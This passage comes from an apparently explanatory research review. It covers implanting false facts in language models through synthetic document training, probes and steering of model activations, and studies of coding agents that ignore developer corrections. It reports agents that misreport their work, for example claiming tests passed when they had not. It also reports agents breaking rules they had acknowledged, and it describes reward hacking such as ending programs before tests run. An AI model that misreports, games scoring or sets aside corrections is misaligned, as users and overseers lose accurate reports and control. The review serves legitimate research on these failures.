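SDF was least reliable for egregious falsehoods. The more probability the unmodified model assigned to a false answer, the more firmly the trained model tended to believe it. That initial probability explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. Egregious falsehoods also needed more varied evidence. Belief in one of them, an invented claim about programmers' comments, fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones.

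The gravity example shows that a model can treat an implanted fact inconsistently. Doubling the distance between two objects cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter under Newton's inverse square law, but would cut it to an eighth under an inverse cube law. The trained model used the cube law to solve physics problems, and the false law also affected its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when asked to critique a text that stated the law, the model could identify it as false.

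A tester would conclude that the model believed the falsehood after setting only physics problems, but not after asking only for the critique. The model seems to have kept both laws and used one or the other depending on how the request was worded. A correction that conflicts with much of what a model has learned could similarly leave it rejecting the old claim when asked about it but still using the claim in calculations.

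### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning might expose conflicts between an implanted fact and the rest of a model's knowledge. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, and six of the facts. They prompted the model to use more steps, analyze more deeply, or think for between five seconds and a working day, or they forced it to use a fixed number of tokens. They also told it to look for contradictions.

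None of these methods consistently reduced belief in the implanted facts. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one trace, it mentioned that 350 °F is common advice for cakes, compared this with the implanted figure of 450 °F, and chose 450 °F.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning may not reward models for questioning what they already believe. They stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, beyond which the model mostly repeated itself. A model trained to check its beliefs might do better with the same amount of reasoning.

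### Standard and adversarial probes

Slocum and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' activations. They trained their standard probe to separate true from false statements about ordinary subjects such as companies, artists and plants, then applied it to the implanted facts. With both prompting and SDF, the probe usually classified the implanted fact as true and the real fact as false, except in the most egregious cases. Prompted models often dropped the same facts when challenged, so the probe classifying a fact as true is not enough to establish a lasting belief.

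A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single model and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained each *adversarial* probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects, then tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all five false facts implanted with SDF about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

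A probe may pick out an implanted fact for reasons other than the model's disbelief. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on whether a statement looked unexpected. Training a model on true but surprising discoveries could produce a similar result.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

SDF needs a new round of training for every fact or set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever fact its prompt contained. Their method, *prompt-conditioned SDF*, trains the model on documents about many false facts. The model learns to predict each document from a system prompt that states the document's fact inside a special tag. They also mixed in true facts and ordinary questions, some with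 no fact in the tag or an irrelevant one, so that the model would otherwise behave normally.

The test puts a fact the model has never seen in the tag. The *belief rate* is the share of replies that act on the fact without citing the prompt as its source in either the answer or the reasoning. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Beyond 100 facts, each tenfold increase in the number of facts added about 0.1.

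The belief rate counts replies that use a fact without mentioning where it came from. In a smaller experiment, the untrained model acted on the fact in 30% of replies, but did so without citing the prompt in 8%. After training on 40 facts, these figures were 57% and 32%. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the facts in about 90% of replies after training, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20%.

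Citing a source isn't evidence of disbelief, because someone can believe a figure and still say which report it came from. As in the coin puzzle, a model also needs to remember the source in case it is withdrawn.

The new beliefs were weaker than those from ordinary SDF when a user disputed them. In this test, the user first said that reliable sources contradicted the model, then claimed to have checked and told the model to correct itself. In a run with 80 facts, the prompt-conditioned model still asserted the false fact at the end of 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

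### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the tag. They rewarded it for acting as if the fact were true without ever naming the prompt as the source. This raised the share of facts that survived both objections from 47% to 55%.

They warn that such training makes the belief rate less trustworthy, because the reward used almost the same standard as the test. A model could increase both the reward and the belief rate by believing the fact more firmly or simply by no longer mentioning the tag. In one failed run, the belief rate was misleading because it reached a perfect 1.0 even though the model had cut its written reasoning to almost nothing.

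Tests of corrections face the same risk. If developers penalised a model whenever it mentioned a withdrawn claim, it would probably mention the claim less often, but the claim could still affect its calculations. A task not used in the training would give better evidence.

### The Jacobian lens

Because the replies had become harder to trust, Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief in the model's activations. They used the *Jacobian lens*, a method from Anthropic that translates activations in the middle of a model into words. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. If hₗ is the activation at layer l, the lens estimates a matrix Jₗ that carries it forward to the model's last layer, then applies the model's own final steps:

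word scores = U · norm(Jₗhₗ)

Here *norm* rescales the numbers and U converts them into a score for every possible token. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens came from a list of English and Chinese words such as "false" and "mistaken". They expected more of these words when a model processed something it took to be false. The table gives the average count in the middle layers just after each model had read the fact.

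| Model | False fact | True fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| SDF model, the fact it was trained on | 0.006 | not reported |
| SDF model, other models' false facts | 0.324 | not reported |
| Prompt-conditioned model | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The prompt-conditioned model showed almost no sign of treating the false fact as false. Sutradhar and Roger got similar results when they repeated the test with a lens fitted to each trained model, so a poorly fitted lens doesn't explain the low reading.

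But the training had also weakened the signal elsewhere. For false statements placed in the system prompt without the tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Facts with a lower reading were more likely to survive a user's objections after reinforcement learning, but not in the prompt-conditioned model. The lens results therefore support the idea that the model had stopped marking the facts as false, but they give little information about how firmly it believed each one.

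Training on false documents can also make a model more credulous in general. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as the mineral "orrenite", were real. The original model gave an average probability of 0.8%, compared with 34% after ordinary SDF and 12% after prompt-conditioned SDF. An implanted belief may therefore seem deep partly because the model has become less sceptical in general.

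### A belief that later training bypasses

If a model has really adopted a new belief, that belief should also affect what it learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this with *reward hacking*, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by ending a program before the tests run. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, but a prompt during training that describes reward hacking as acceptable can prevent the wider misbehaviour.

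Jose and Stastny tried to implant the same idea in advance by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model passed behavioural tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues. It held to the idea in debate, applied it to related questions and judged its own exploits more favourably. Yet after it learned to reward hack, its average misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents.

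In a second experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences. The model had no strong association between the two beforehand, and this time the link shaped what it learned from the later training. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association more reliably than it can override an old one, which a correction usually has to do.

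The evidence comes from one model and one training environment. The implanted idea was also closer to a value judgement than a fact, and the documents had increased one kind of misbehaviour even before the model learned to reward hack. Still, the model passed the behavioural tests of belief depth, yet the implanted idea did not affect later learning as expected.

### Belief, pretence and stubbornness

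Of the three criteria, use in related tasks is the most likely to be necessary for belief. If a model can make the inferences a task requires but never applies a fact where it matters, it hasn't taken up the fact in any useful sense. Internal resemblance may not be necessary, since a model could believe a fact and still carry traces of how it learned it.

A model can pass much of the test by pretending to believe a fact. Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct and multiple-choice questions, but much worse when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. They also created situations in which the false answer would cause real harm. For subtle facts and past events, the pretending model gave that answer much less often than the SDF model. These situations are a useful test because a pretending model has a reason to stop without being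 told that the fact is false.

A model that only pretended to believe a fact could pass every behavioural test if it kept up the pretence throughout, and a prompt alone was often enough to satisfy the standard probe. This is less of a problem for measuring reliance, because a pretence that never stops affects code and advice in the same way as a belief, but there is a danger that the pretence will stop under conditions nobody thought to test.

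Robustness is the least reliable sign of good updating, because the critic in these tests is right. Sutradhar and Roger gave a model a prompt saying that Netflix was founded in 1998, though it was founded in 1997. The model kept replying that the statement was accurate, even after being told twice that reliable sources disagreed. This counts as a deeply held belief in the test, but a user trying to correct the model would consider it a failure.

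Resistance is sometimes reasonable, though. In the Kansas debate, the critic offered no evidence about the vote and argued mainly that a 52% to 48% margin was too narrow to have such immediate legal effects. That is a poor argument, and someone who believed the amendment had passed would have been right to reject it.

A better test would compare a model's responses to good evidence and to equally confident bad evidence, as Tran did with right and wrong answers. Slocum and colleagues came close with simulated web searches. SDF models largely gave up their false beliefs when the search returned a detailed account of the truth. But for most kinds of fact, an unmodified model adopted the falsehood about as readily when the search returned a detailed account of it. The models responded to whatever the search returned, with little sign that they distinguished corrections from new errors.

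## Measurements inside the model

When a model repeats an old claim after a correction, it may have lost the new claim, or it may still represent it internally but fail to use it. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers read the model's activations, then change them to see whether the answer also changes.

### Fitting a probe

To fit a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on many examples with known labels, such as right and wrong answers. For each example, the researcher records the activations at one layer and one point in the text, often the last token of the answer. This gives a vector h for each example. Fitting means finding a weight for every number in the vector, and a constant b, so that

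score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. The term w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The model itself stays the same.

The researcher then has to test the probe on new questions. In Llama 3.1 8B each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on 2,000 examples can usually separate them perfectly even if the labels are random. Tran's probe seemed to follow whichever answer a model kept, but this pattern mostly disappeared on new questions.

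Another check is to refit the probe with scrambled labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a fixed random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising it. They defined *selectivity* as the probe's score on the real labels minus its score on the random ones. On a grammar task, linear probes had higher selectivity than more complex probes with similar accuracy.

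A control that scrambles a probe's training labels has to leave other clues in place. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states lead to success on a task. Such a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the text, because states at some positions lead to success more often. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. Probes were scored by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The real probes scored higher than the control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B.

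### Testing causes

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the difference between availability and causal use well established. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early probing studies that looked for the length of a sentence in a model's activations. A model could carry that information without it affecting which capital city the model names. The risk of mistaking availability for use grows with the power of the probe, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cites a warning that a complex probe may infer features the network never uses.

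Steering tests for a causal effect by adding a vector to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

A common choice for v is the average activation for one kind of example minus the average for the other, and α sets the strength. If the behaviour changes, the researcher still has to rule out general disruption of the model as the cause, usually by adding a random vector of the same length for comparison.

Researchers can also run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect and copy some of the internal activations from the first run into the second. If the second run then gives the first run's answer, those activations carry the information that differs between the inputs. ROME uses a similar method to find where a model stores a fact.

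### Why models rarely take back wrong answers

Yuqing Yang and Robin Jia used probes and steering in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* They wanted wrong answers that a model had the knowledge to reject. Their questions either set two conditions, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", or named a celebrity's lesser-known parent and asked for a child of that parent. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton" to the first question, they asked it separately where Clinton was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it in these checks. They then put the original question and wrong answer back in the context and let the model continue from there.

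The models seldom retracted their wrong answers. On the birthplace questions, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of them, Olmo 2 7B 13% and Qwen2.5-7B 11%. On the celebrity questions, the rates were 15%, 1.5% and 3%, respectively. Llama 3.1 70B retracted more often, at 53% on its own set of birthplace questions. Yang and Jia left out models trained to reason at length, which often change their answers midway.

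To find out why, they trained a probe on 2,400 right and wrong answers to trivia and science questions, then applied it to the new answers. The probe predicted correctness poorly, often rating wrong answers as right, but it was much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Even if the model could correctly state Clinton's birthplace, its internal state just after giving Clinton's name as a wrong answer could resemble the state that follows a right one. Three measures of the model's uncertainty predicted retraction barely better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.53.

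Yang and Jia then steered the models along the average difference between right and wrong trivia answers, changing only the last token of each new answer. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B for 1,202 answers to birthplace questions, half of them right. The last column follows from the precision figures they report.

| Version of the model | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
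|---|---|---|
| Original | 26% | 3% |
| Steered towards "wrong" | 93% | 87% |
| Steered towards "right" | 1% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned to judge its answers | 85% | 24% |
| Fine-tuned, steered towards "wrong" | 100% | over 99% |
| Fine-tuned, steered towards "right" | 28% | 3% |

Steering controlled whether the model retracted an answer but did not enable it to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that the direction causes retraction, but it is less certain that the direction represents belief. With too much steering, models wrote "nor" or "Nope" straight after the answer, so the direction may partly represent a tendency to reject rather than a judgement about truth.

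A test on arithmetic makes it less likely that steering only adds words of rejection. Yang and Jia took 188 wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B and steered the model near the first mistake in each. The model reached the correct result in 38% of cases when steered towards "wrong" and in 18% when steered towards "right". Disturbing the calculation in either direction fixed some errors, but steering towards "wrong" fixed about twice as many.

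Yang and Jia found two ways the direction affects retraction. In the simpler one, a model in the "right" state tends to end its reply at once, while a model in the "wrong" state goes on to add details such as a birthplace, which can expose the conflict. When they added the word "is" after each answer to keep the model writing, Llama's retraction rate for wrong birthplace answers rose from 26% to 57% without any steering. The rate on the celebrity questions stayed at about 14%.

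The other pathway runs through attention. An attention head computes *attention weights* (distinct from the fixed weights set in training), which set how much it draws from each earlier token, and *value vectors*, which hold what it draws. Yang and Jia separately copied each of these from a model steered towards "wrong" into an unsteered one, keeping the added "is". Copying the attention weights of selected heads raised retraction of wrong birthplace answers only from 57% to 59%, while copying the value vectors raised it to 98%. Steering therefore worked mainly by changing what information later tokens could get from the answer.

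Fine-tuning the model to write "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer" after each name improved retraction. After this training, the original probe's predictions matched the truth more closely, and the original steering direction still worked. Yang and Jia conclude that training changed the model's internal judgement as well as its wording. But they trained and tested on the same kinds of question, and the fine-tuned model also rejected about a quarter of its correct answers.

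### When an old value wins

When a user corrects a model, the model no longer has to notice the mistake by itself, but its context now contains both the old answer and the new one. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a variable is given several values in turn in a text and the model is then asked for the current one.

Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect when the variable had only one value, even in a long text. In an 80-line prompt, its accuracy was 70% with two earlier values and 38% with eight. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable, more often recent ones. With eight old values, 44% of these errors were the latest old value, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

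The same error appeared in a set of 1,200 dialogues about a user's preferences. In one, the user likes to learn visually, then switches to reading. Near the end, the user mentions that visual learning is no longer their preference. Asked for the latest preference, Qwen answered "visual". In 600 matched pairs of dialogues, moving such a reminder from much earlier to just before the question raised Qwen's rate of old answers from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o gave no old answers in either version. A correction that names the old claim may therefore make the model more likely to repeat it, at least in a small model.

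Guo and colleagues fitted a probe to identify the current value among 21 candidates from activations at the point where the model answers. They tested it on dialogues outside its training set. When the model answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen and 82.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. With shuffled labels, the average was between 3% and 6%. After an adjustment for prompt length, the probe did about seven percentage points worse on errors than on correct answers, so the current value was a little harder to read but had not disappeared.

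They next measured how attention divided between old and current values. For each head, they added up the attention on each group and calculated the *old-value share*:

ρ = A_old / (A_old + A_current)

If a head puts 0.18 of its attention on old values and 0.12 on the current one, ρ is 0.6. Averaged over heads and adjusted for prompt length, ρ was 19.4 percentage points higher when Qwen gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama the difference was 1.2 points, which was within the margin of error. Guo and colleagues call the shift towards old values *attention drift*. They found some drift in five models, even when the answer was right, compared with texts of the same length without conflicting values. Drift therefore doesn't always produce an error.

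To test its causal role, they took 120 prompts that Qwen had failed and made a matching version of each that it could answer. The matching version had the same values in the same places, but the earlier values belonged to other variables. They copied components from the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of the difference this restored:

R = 100 × (g_replaced − g_failed) / (g_successful − g_failed)

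Here g is the model's score for the current value minus its score for the old one. Copying activations from late layers restored 78% of the gap, while copying them from early and middle layers restored none of it. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing a *query* from the current position with that token's *key*. Copying only the keys of the old values restored 49% of the gap. So the failure comes largely from how strongly old values match the question late in the computation.

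In 39 of 121 failures, Pythia-160M, a very small model, already favoured the old value just after the update. In the other 82, it came to favour the old value only as it processed later text. Someone who tests a model straight after a correction could therefore miss most such failures. Repairing the key of the update fixed 93% of failures when the question came immediately, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation came first.

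### How old values add up

Guo and colleagues explain the competition with a model of a single attention layer. It assumes that the layer copies a value with a probability equal to the attention that value receives. If value i has the score sᵢ, then:

P(i) = e^sᵢ / Σⱼ e^sⱼ

Suppose the current value scores 1 and every old value scores 0. The current value then has a weight of e¹, or about 2.72, compared with 1 for each old value.

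| Number of old values | Current value | Each old value | All old values together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| 4 | 40% | 15% | 60% |
| 8 | 25% | 9% | 75% |

With four old values, the layer is more likely to copy one of them than the current value, even though the current value is unchanged.

This can't be the whole explanation. Even in the last row, the current value is more likely than any single old one, so a model that always picks the most probable answer would still be right. Guo and colleagues generally had their models answer this way, and the models still failed. In those cases, an old value must have been more probable than the current one by the time the model answered.

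Position can cause a model to favor an old value over the current one. Many models mark position by rotating queries and keys, so the match between two tokens can rise and fall with their distance. Guo and colleagues give an example in which the rotation repeats every ten positions. If the current value is one position back and the old value is five back, the current value gets about six times as much attention. Moving both five positions further back reverses that ratio, even though the current value is still the more recent. In one attention head of Pythia-160M, the strongest old value outscored the current one on average when the model failed.

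In the single-layer model, the current value's share also falls towards zero as old values accumulate. Full-size models do not necessarily behave this way. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) found that when a prompt repeats an assertion, a model's activations settle at a limit that depends on the question. For some questions, no amount of repetition changes the answer.

### Redirecting attention

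If the model has the right value but selects another, shifting its attention might be enough to correct the answer. Guo and colleagues added a number β to the attention scores of the current value and subtracted it from those of the old ones, in selected heads and only at the end of the prompt. In the example with eight old values, a β of 1 would raise the current value's share from 25% to 72%. The table compares this repair with a written reminder of the current value, by percentage of right answers on 960 dialogues.

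| Model | No repair | Attention shifted | Written reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 95 | 99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 93 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 89 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 81 | 98 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47 | 92 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fixed β) | 38 | 69 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (fixed β) | 41 | 42 | 99 |

In the first five models, β varied with each prompt. In every model, the repair kept at least 98% of the answers that had been right. Shifting attention at random positions or in random heads brought no such gains, and reversing the shift made the models worse. These results are evidence that attention is a cause of the errors, including in Llama, where the old-value share hadn't clearly separated errors from right answers.

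The repair has limited practical use. A separate program must first find the current value by matching the fixed phrases the dialogues use for updates, and that program could answer the question itself. The method also needs labelled examples for choosing the heads and access to the model's internals. Guo and colleagues tested it only on direct questions about the value. They didn't check whether shifting the model's attention would also lead it to plan a study session around reading.

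### Stronger models and long histories

Newer models can handle far more updates. When a variable had 256 old values, GPT-4o returned one of them on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it could reason briefly before answering. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly.

Frontier models often failed when they had to work out the current state themselves. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software packages among 16 slots, then asked what was in one slot. The model had to ignore operations that had been cancelled or belonged to a test area. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, gave 13 wrong answers and ran out of space on the other nine. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt listed the final contents of the slots.

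These errors may have little to do with attention drift. The text never states the answer to a log question as a current value, so the model has to calculate it. In one case, Opus traced a parcel correctly through 210 moves and then misread a single step. All 13 of its wrong answers named an item that had previously been in the slot, but after so many moves almost any of the 16 items would have been there. Nobody outside the companies can check the models' activations.

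A different test by Guo and colleagues is closer to an ordinary correction. They gave four reasoning models a series of requirements for booking venues or scheduling sessions, with some later requirements replacing or withdrawing earlier ones, and asked for the best plan. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each found the best plan on 88 to 95 of the 96 prompts that included the full history of requirements. None of the remaining replies chose a worse plan; they were unusable, mostly because they broke the answer format or stopped early. These models applied the rules for withdrawing a requirement in their decisions when those rules were explicit.

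### Two kinds of failure

In Yang and Jia's experiments, the probe usually gave no sign that the model had registered its answer as wrong. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the right value was easy to read, but the model chose another. These failures need different remedies. Steering a model towards "wrong" can make it reject a name but doesn't supply a better one, and shifting attention helps only if the right value is already in the context. A model that has just received a correction is more at risk of choosing the wrong value when the right one is available. Failure to register an error matters when nobody has pointed out the mistake.

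However, part of the contrast may come from how the probes were trained. Yang and Jia trained theirs on unrelated questions, while Guo and colleagues trained theirs on the same 21 values they tested. Yang and Jia also trained a second probe on Llama 3.1 8B's own right and wrong answers to birthplace questions, and it classified 82% of new answers correctly. When they steered the model towards "wrong" only on answers that this probe classified as wrong, the model retracted 74% of its wrong answers and 18% of its right ones.

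So Llama, too, probably contained some information about the error, in a form that didn't lead it to retract. The second probe may also have learned patterns specific to those questions. Fitting both types of probe in both experiments would show how different the failures are.

### Activations over a conversation

A probe can also change its meaning as a conversation goes on. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe for factual accuracy in Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For each question q, they compared the probe's score φ for the right answer, a⁺, with its score for the wrong one, a⁻, and added up the differences:

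margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

A positive margin means the probe separates truth from falsehood correctly overall. After a user declared "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the margin became negative. Lampinen and colleagues then trained a probe that also worked in opposite-day conversations. Its readings still reversed in two other conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and one in which the model claimed spiritual powers, but only for questions on those topics. Its readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same.

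Corrections are hard to measure with a probe because they happen partway through a conversation, and the conversation can change what the probe's direction represents. If the probe classifies a withdrawn claim as true, the model may still believe the claim, or the direction may now represent something else. Testing the probe on unrelated facts wouldn't show which has happened, because those readings can stay normal while readings on the disputed topic reverse. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a fixed direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

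Earlier behaviour is also reflected in a model's activations. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) followed three open models through conversations and recorded whether each reply contained a factual error, a refusal or sycophancy. They added the probability that a behaviour present in one reply is present in the next to the probability that a behaviour absent from one reply is absent from the next. The sum would be 1 if the previous reply made no difference, and it averaged 1.31. It tended to be higher where the model's activations with and without the behaviour were further apart (correlation 0.78).

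The conversations contained no corrections. Much of the persistence may come from how the conversations were designed, because each question resembled the one before it and a model would often respond the same way without any influence from its last reply. When Simhi and colleagues held the question fixed in Llama 3.1 8B and varied only what came before it, the sum fell to between 1.03 and 1.20. In conversations that jumped between unrelated topics, the activations remained about as far apart, but the behaviour persisted much less.

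## Evidence from systems in use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the corrections. Records from systems in use contain corrections that people made because they needed something fixed, and findings that journals withdrew. These records usually lack the two comparison arms of a three-arm test, so they can show that an old behaviour or claim came back, but seldom why.

### Rules that agents can read and still break

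A *coding agent* is a model that works on a software project by editing files and running commands. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 32 long transcripts of one developer's work with such agents over about two months. In 142 cases, they could pair a correction from the developer with behaviour that violated it. They turned 19 of these cases into test tasks with 29 checks, and left the relevant preference out of each task's instructions. The other 123 cases supplied the memories and rules that the agents received.

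In one case, which the paper paraphrases, the developer complained, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." An agent passes the matching check only if no debug files remain in the project when it finishes, even if it has promised to remove them. The table gives average compliance across six models.

| What the agent received | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories, retrieved by the memory system Mem0 | 42.5% |
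| The rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, each tied to a check on the work | 70.1% |

Zhou and colleagues call the difference between having a correction available and acting on it the *access–compliance gap*. The Mem0 result may reflect failures to retrieve the right memory as well as failures to act on it. Retrieval can't explain why agents that had every rule in view still failed 45% of the checks. Agents with no rules failed 68.4%, so the full list prevented only about a third of the violations. Adding checks prevented a little over half.

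Some agents acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plan, then delivered work that broke it. Others recognised the preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task. The paper gives no count of either kind, so it is unclear how much of the gap each explains.

The sample is also small, and Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose preferences that had caused repeated friction for one developer, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents generally disobey people. The checks that agents received during the work covered the same preferences as the final scoring, which favours the condition with checks.

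### Checks and reminders

A larger test compared checks with reminders more directly. Simulated users corrected agents on a set of learning tasks, and the TellOnce system turned the corrections into rules. Zhou and colleagues then froze the rules and gave the agents new tasks with no further corrections. In the ClawArena tasks, information changes as the agent works, and the MemoryArena tasks involve planning travel. The figures are percentages of replies or pieces of work with at least one confirmed violation.

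| Tasks and model | No memory | Relevant rules as text | Rules and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

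In travel planning, written rules accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On ClawArena, checks lowered the violation rate by a further 15 to 16 points for each model and made little difference to how well the agents did the tasks. Results varied a lot between the three simulated users, and the checks used computation that the other conditions did not have, but the effect was in the same direction in all six comparisons.

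The checks could block an action before the agent took it, comment on a file after the agent wrote it, or send a reply back for revision. An agent can therefore end up following a rule that had no influence on its first attempt, and the old behaviour might well return if the developer switched off the checks. Checks are a good way to get correct work from an agent, but the improvement is weak evidence that the agent has updated its beliefs.

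### Corrections in ordinary coding sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied many more developers in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysing 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They defined *misalignment* as a breakdown that is visible because the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. GPT-5.4 searched the sessions for these breakdowns, and a second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates, leaving 16,118. Two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

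In 38.3% of the episodes, the agent had violated an explicit constraint. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, even after repeated objections. But Tang and colleagues don't report how often agents repeated an error after being corrected. They attributed only 4.3% of episodes to the agent losing earlier context and 36.5% to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. The second label was partly a default for cases without a more specific cause, and the automated cause labels matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

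In 22.6% of the episodes, the agent misreported the state of its own work, for example by saying that a test or an upload had succeeded when it hadn't. More than a quarter of these misreports also involved a violated constraint, with the agent claiming to have met a condition the developer had set although the conversation contained evidence that it hadn't. These cases make up about 6% of all episodes. They resemble accepting a correction and then carrying on as before, but the condition may have come from the original request rather than from a correction.

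The frequency of such reports depends heavily on how they are defined. The episodes found by Tang and colleagues amount to about 18 inaccurate reports per 100 sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the research group Transluce in which agents oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions from an overlapping collection.

SWE-chat is an archive of sessions from developers who agreed to public logging. Its first release supplied 5,785 of the sessions that Tang and colleagues used, and by September 2026 it held almost 18,000. Users of the agent Claude Code pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, or 50% counting interruptions. Baumann and colleagues count three kinds of pushback: corrections, which redirect the agent or give it missing information; rejections, which undo or refuse its work; and failure reports, which tell it that something is broken.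 Some pushback therefore adds a new requirement instead of pointing out an error.

One SWE-chat session comes close to a repeated factual mistake. Even after the user corrected the agent, which was working on an animation, it kept changing the wrong setting and never checked its assumption about what the setting did. This is a clear example but not a typical one, since automated ratings put the session among the least successful in the archive.

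### What persistence across sessions shows

Tang and colleagues also found that misalignment tends to recur. If a session contained any misalignment, the next session in the same project did too 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without misalignment. Every type of problem was also more likely than chance to be followed by the same type.

This could mean that corrections fail to carry over from one session to the next. But differences between projects could produce the same numbers. Suppose half of all projects are easy and have misalignment in 20% of sessions, while the other half are hard and have it in 62%. Suppose also that no session affects the next. A session with misalignment is then more likely to come from a hard project, so its successor has misalignment with probability:

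(0.20² + 0.62²) / (0.20 + 0.62) ≈ 0.52

After a session without misalignment, the probability is:

(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.62 × 0.38) / (0.80 + 0.38) ≈ 0.34

These invented projects reproduce the observed figures without any failure to learn from corrections. A developer who objects to more of what an agent does would have the same effect as a hard project.

The conversation showed a problem being resolved in only 9.3% of episodes, and in 91.5% of those the agent fixed it after the developer objected. These figures probably understate how often agents correct themselves, because an episode entered the sample only if the developer had pushed back, which excluded most errors that agents fixed unprompted. The 90.7% with no visible resolution aren't all failures either, because developers often move on without confirming that a fix worked.

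Misalignment per user message fell over the period, while constraint violations and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the remaining cases. Because the overall rate fell, these two problems did not necessarily become more common.

### A recovery rate with and without a control

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that engineers at Meta tested against a control group. A second model watches a coding agent and inserts a correction when it detects a problem such as an ignored instruction, an endless loop or a badly formed command. An automated judge put the agent's recovery rate at 91% across 5,194 sessions with one correction and 79% across 5,360 sessions with several.

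Those figures have no comparison group, and some agents would have recovered without a correction. Nanda and colleagues noticed that a delayed correction sometimes arrived after the agent had already solved its problem. In a separate test, they ran the detector on two random groups of sessions and inserted corrections in only one. The detector found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its inspections in the group without corrections and 15.1% in the group with them, a relative reduction of about a fifth.

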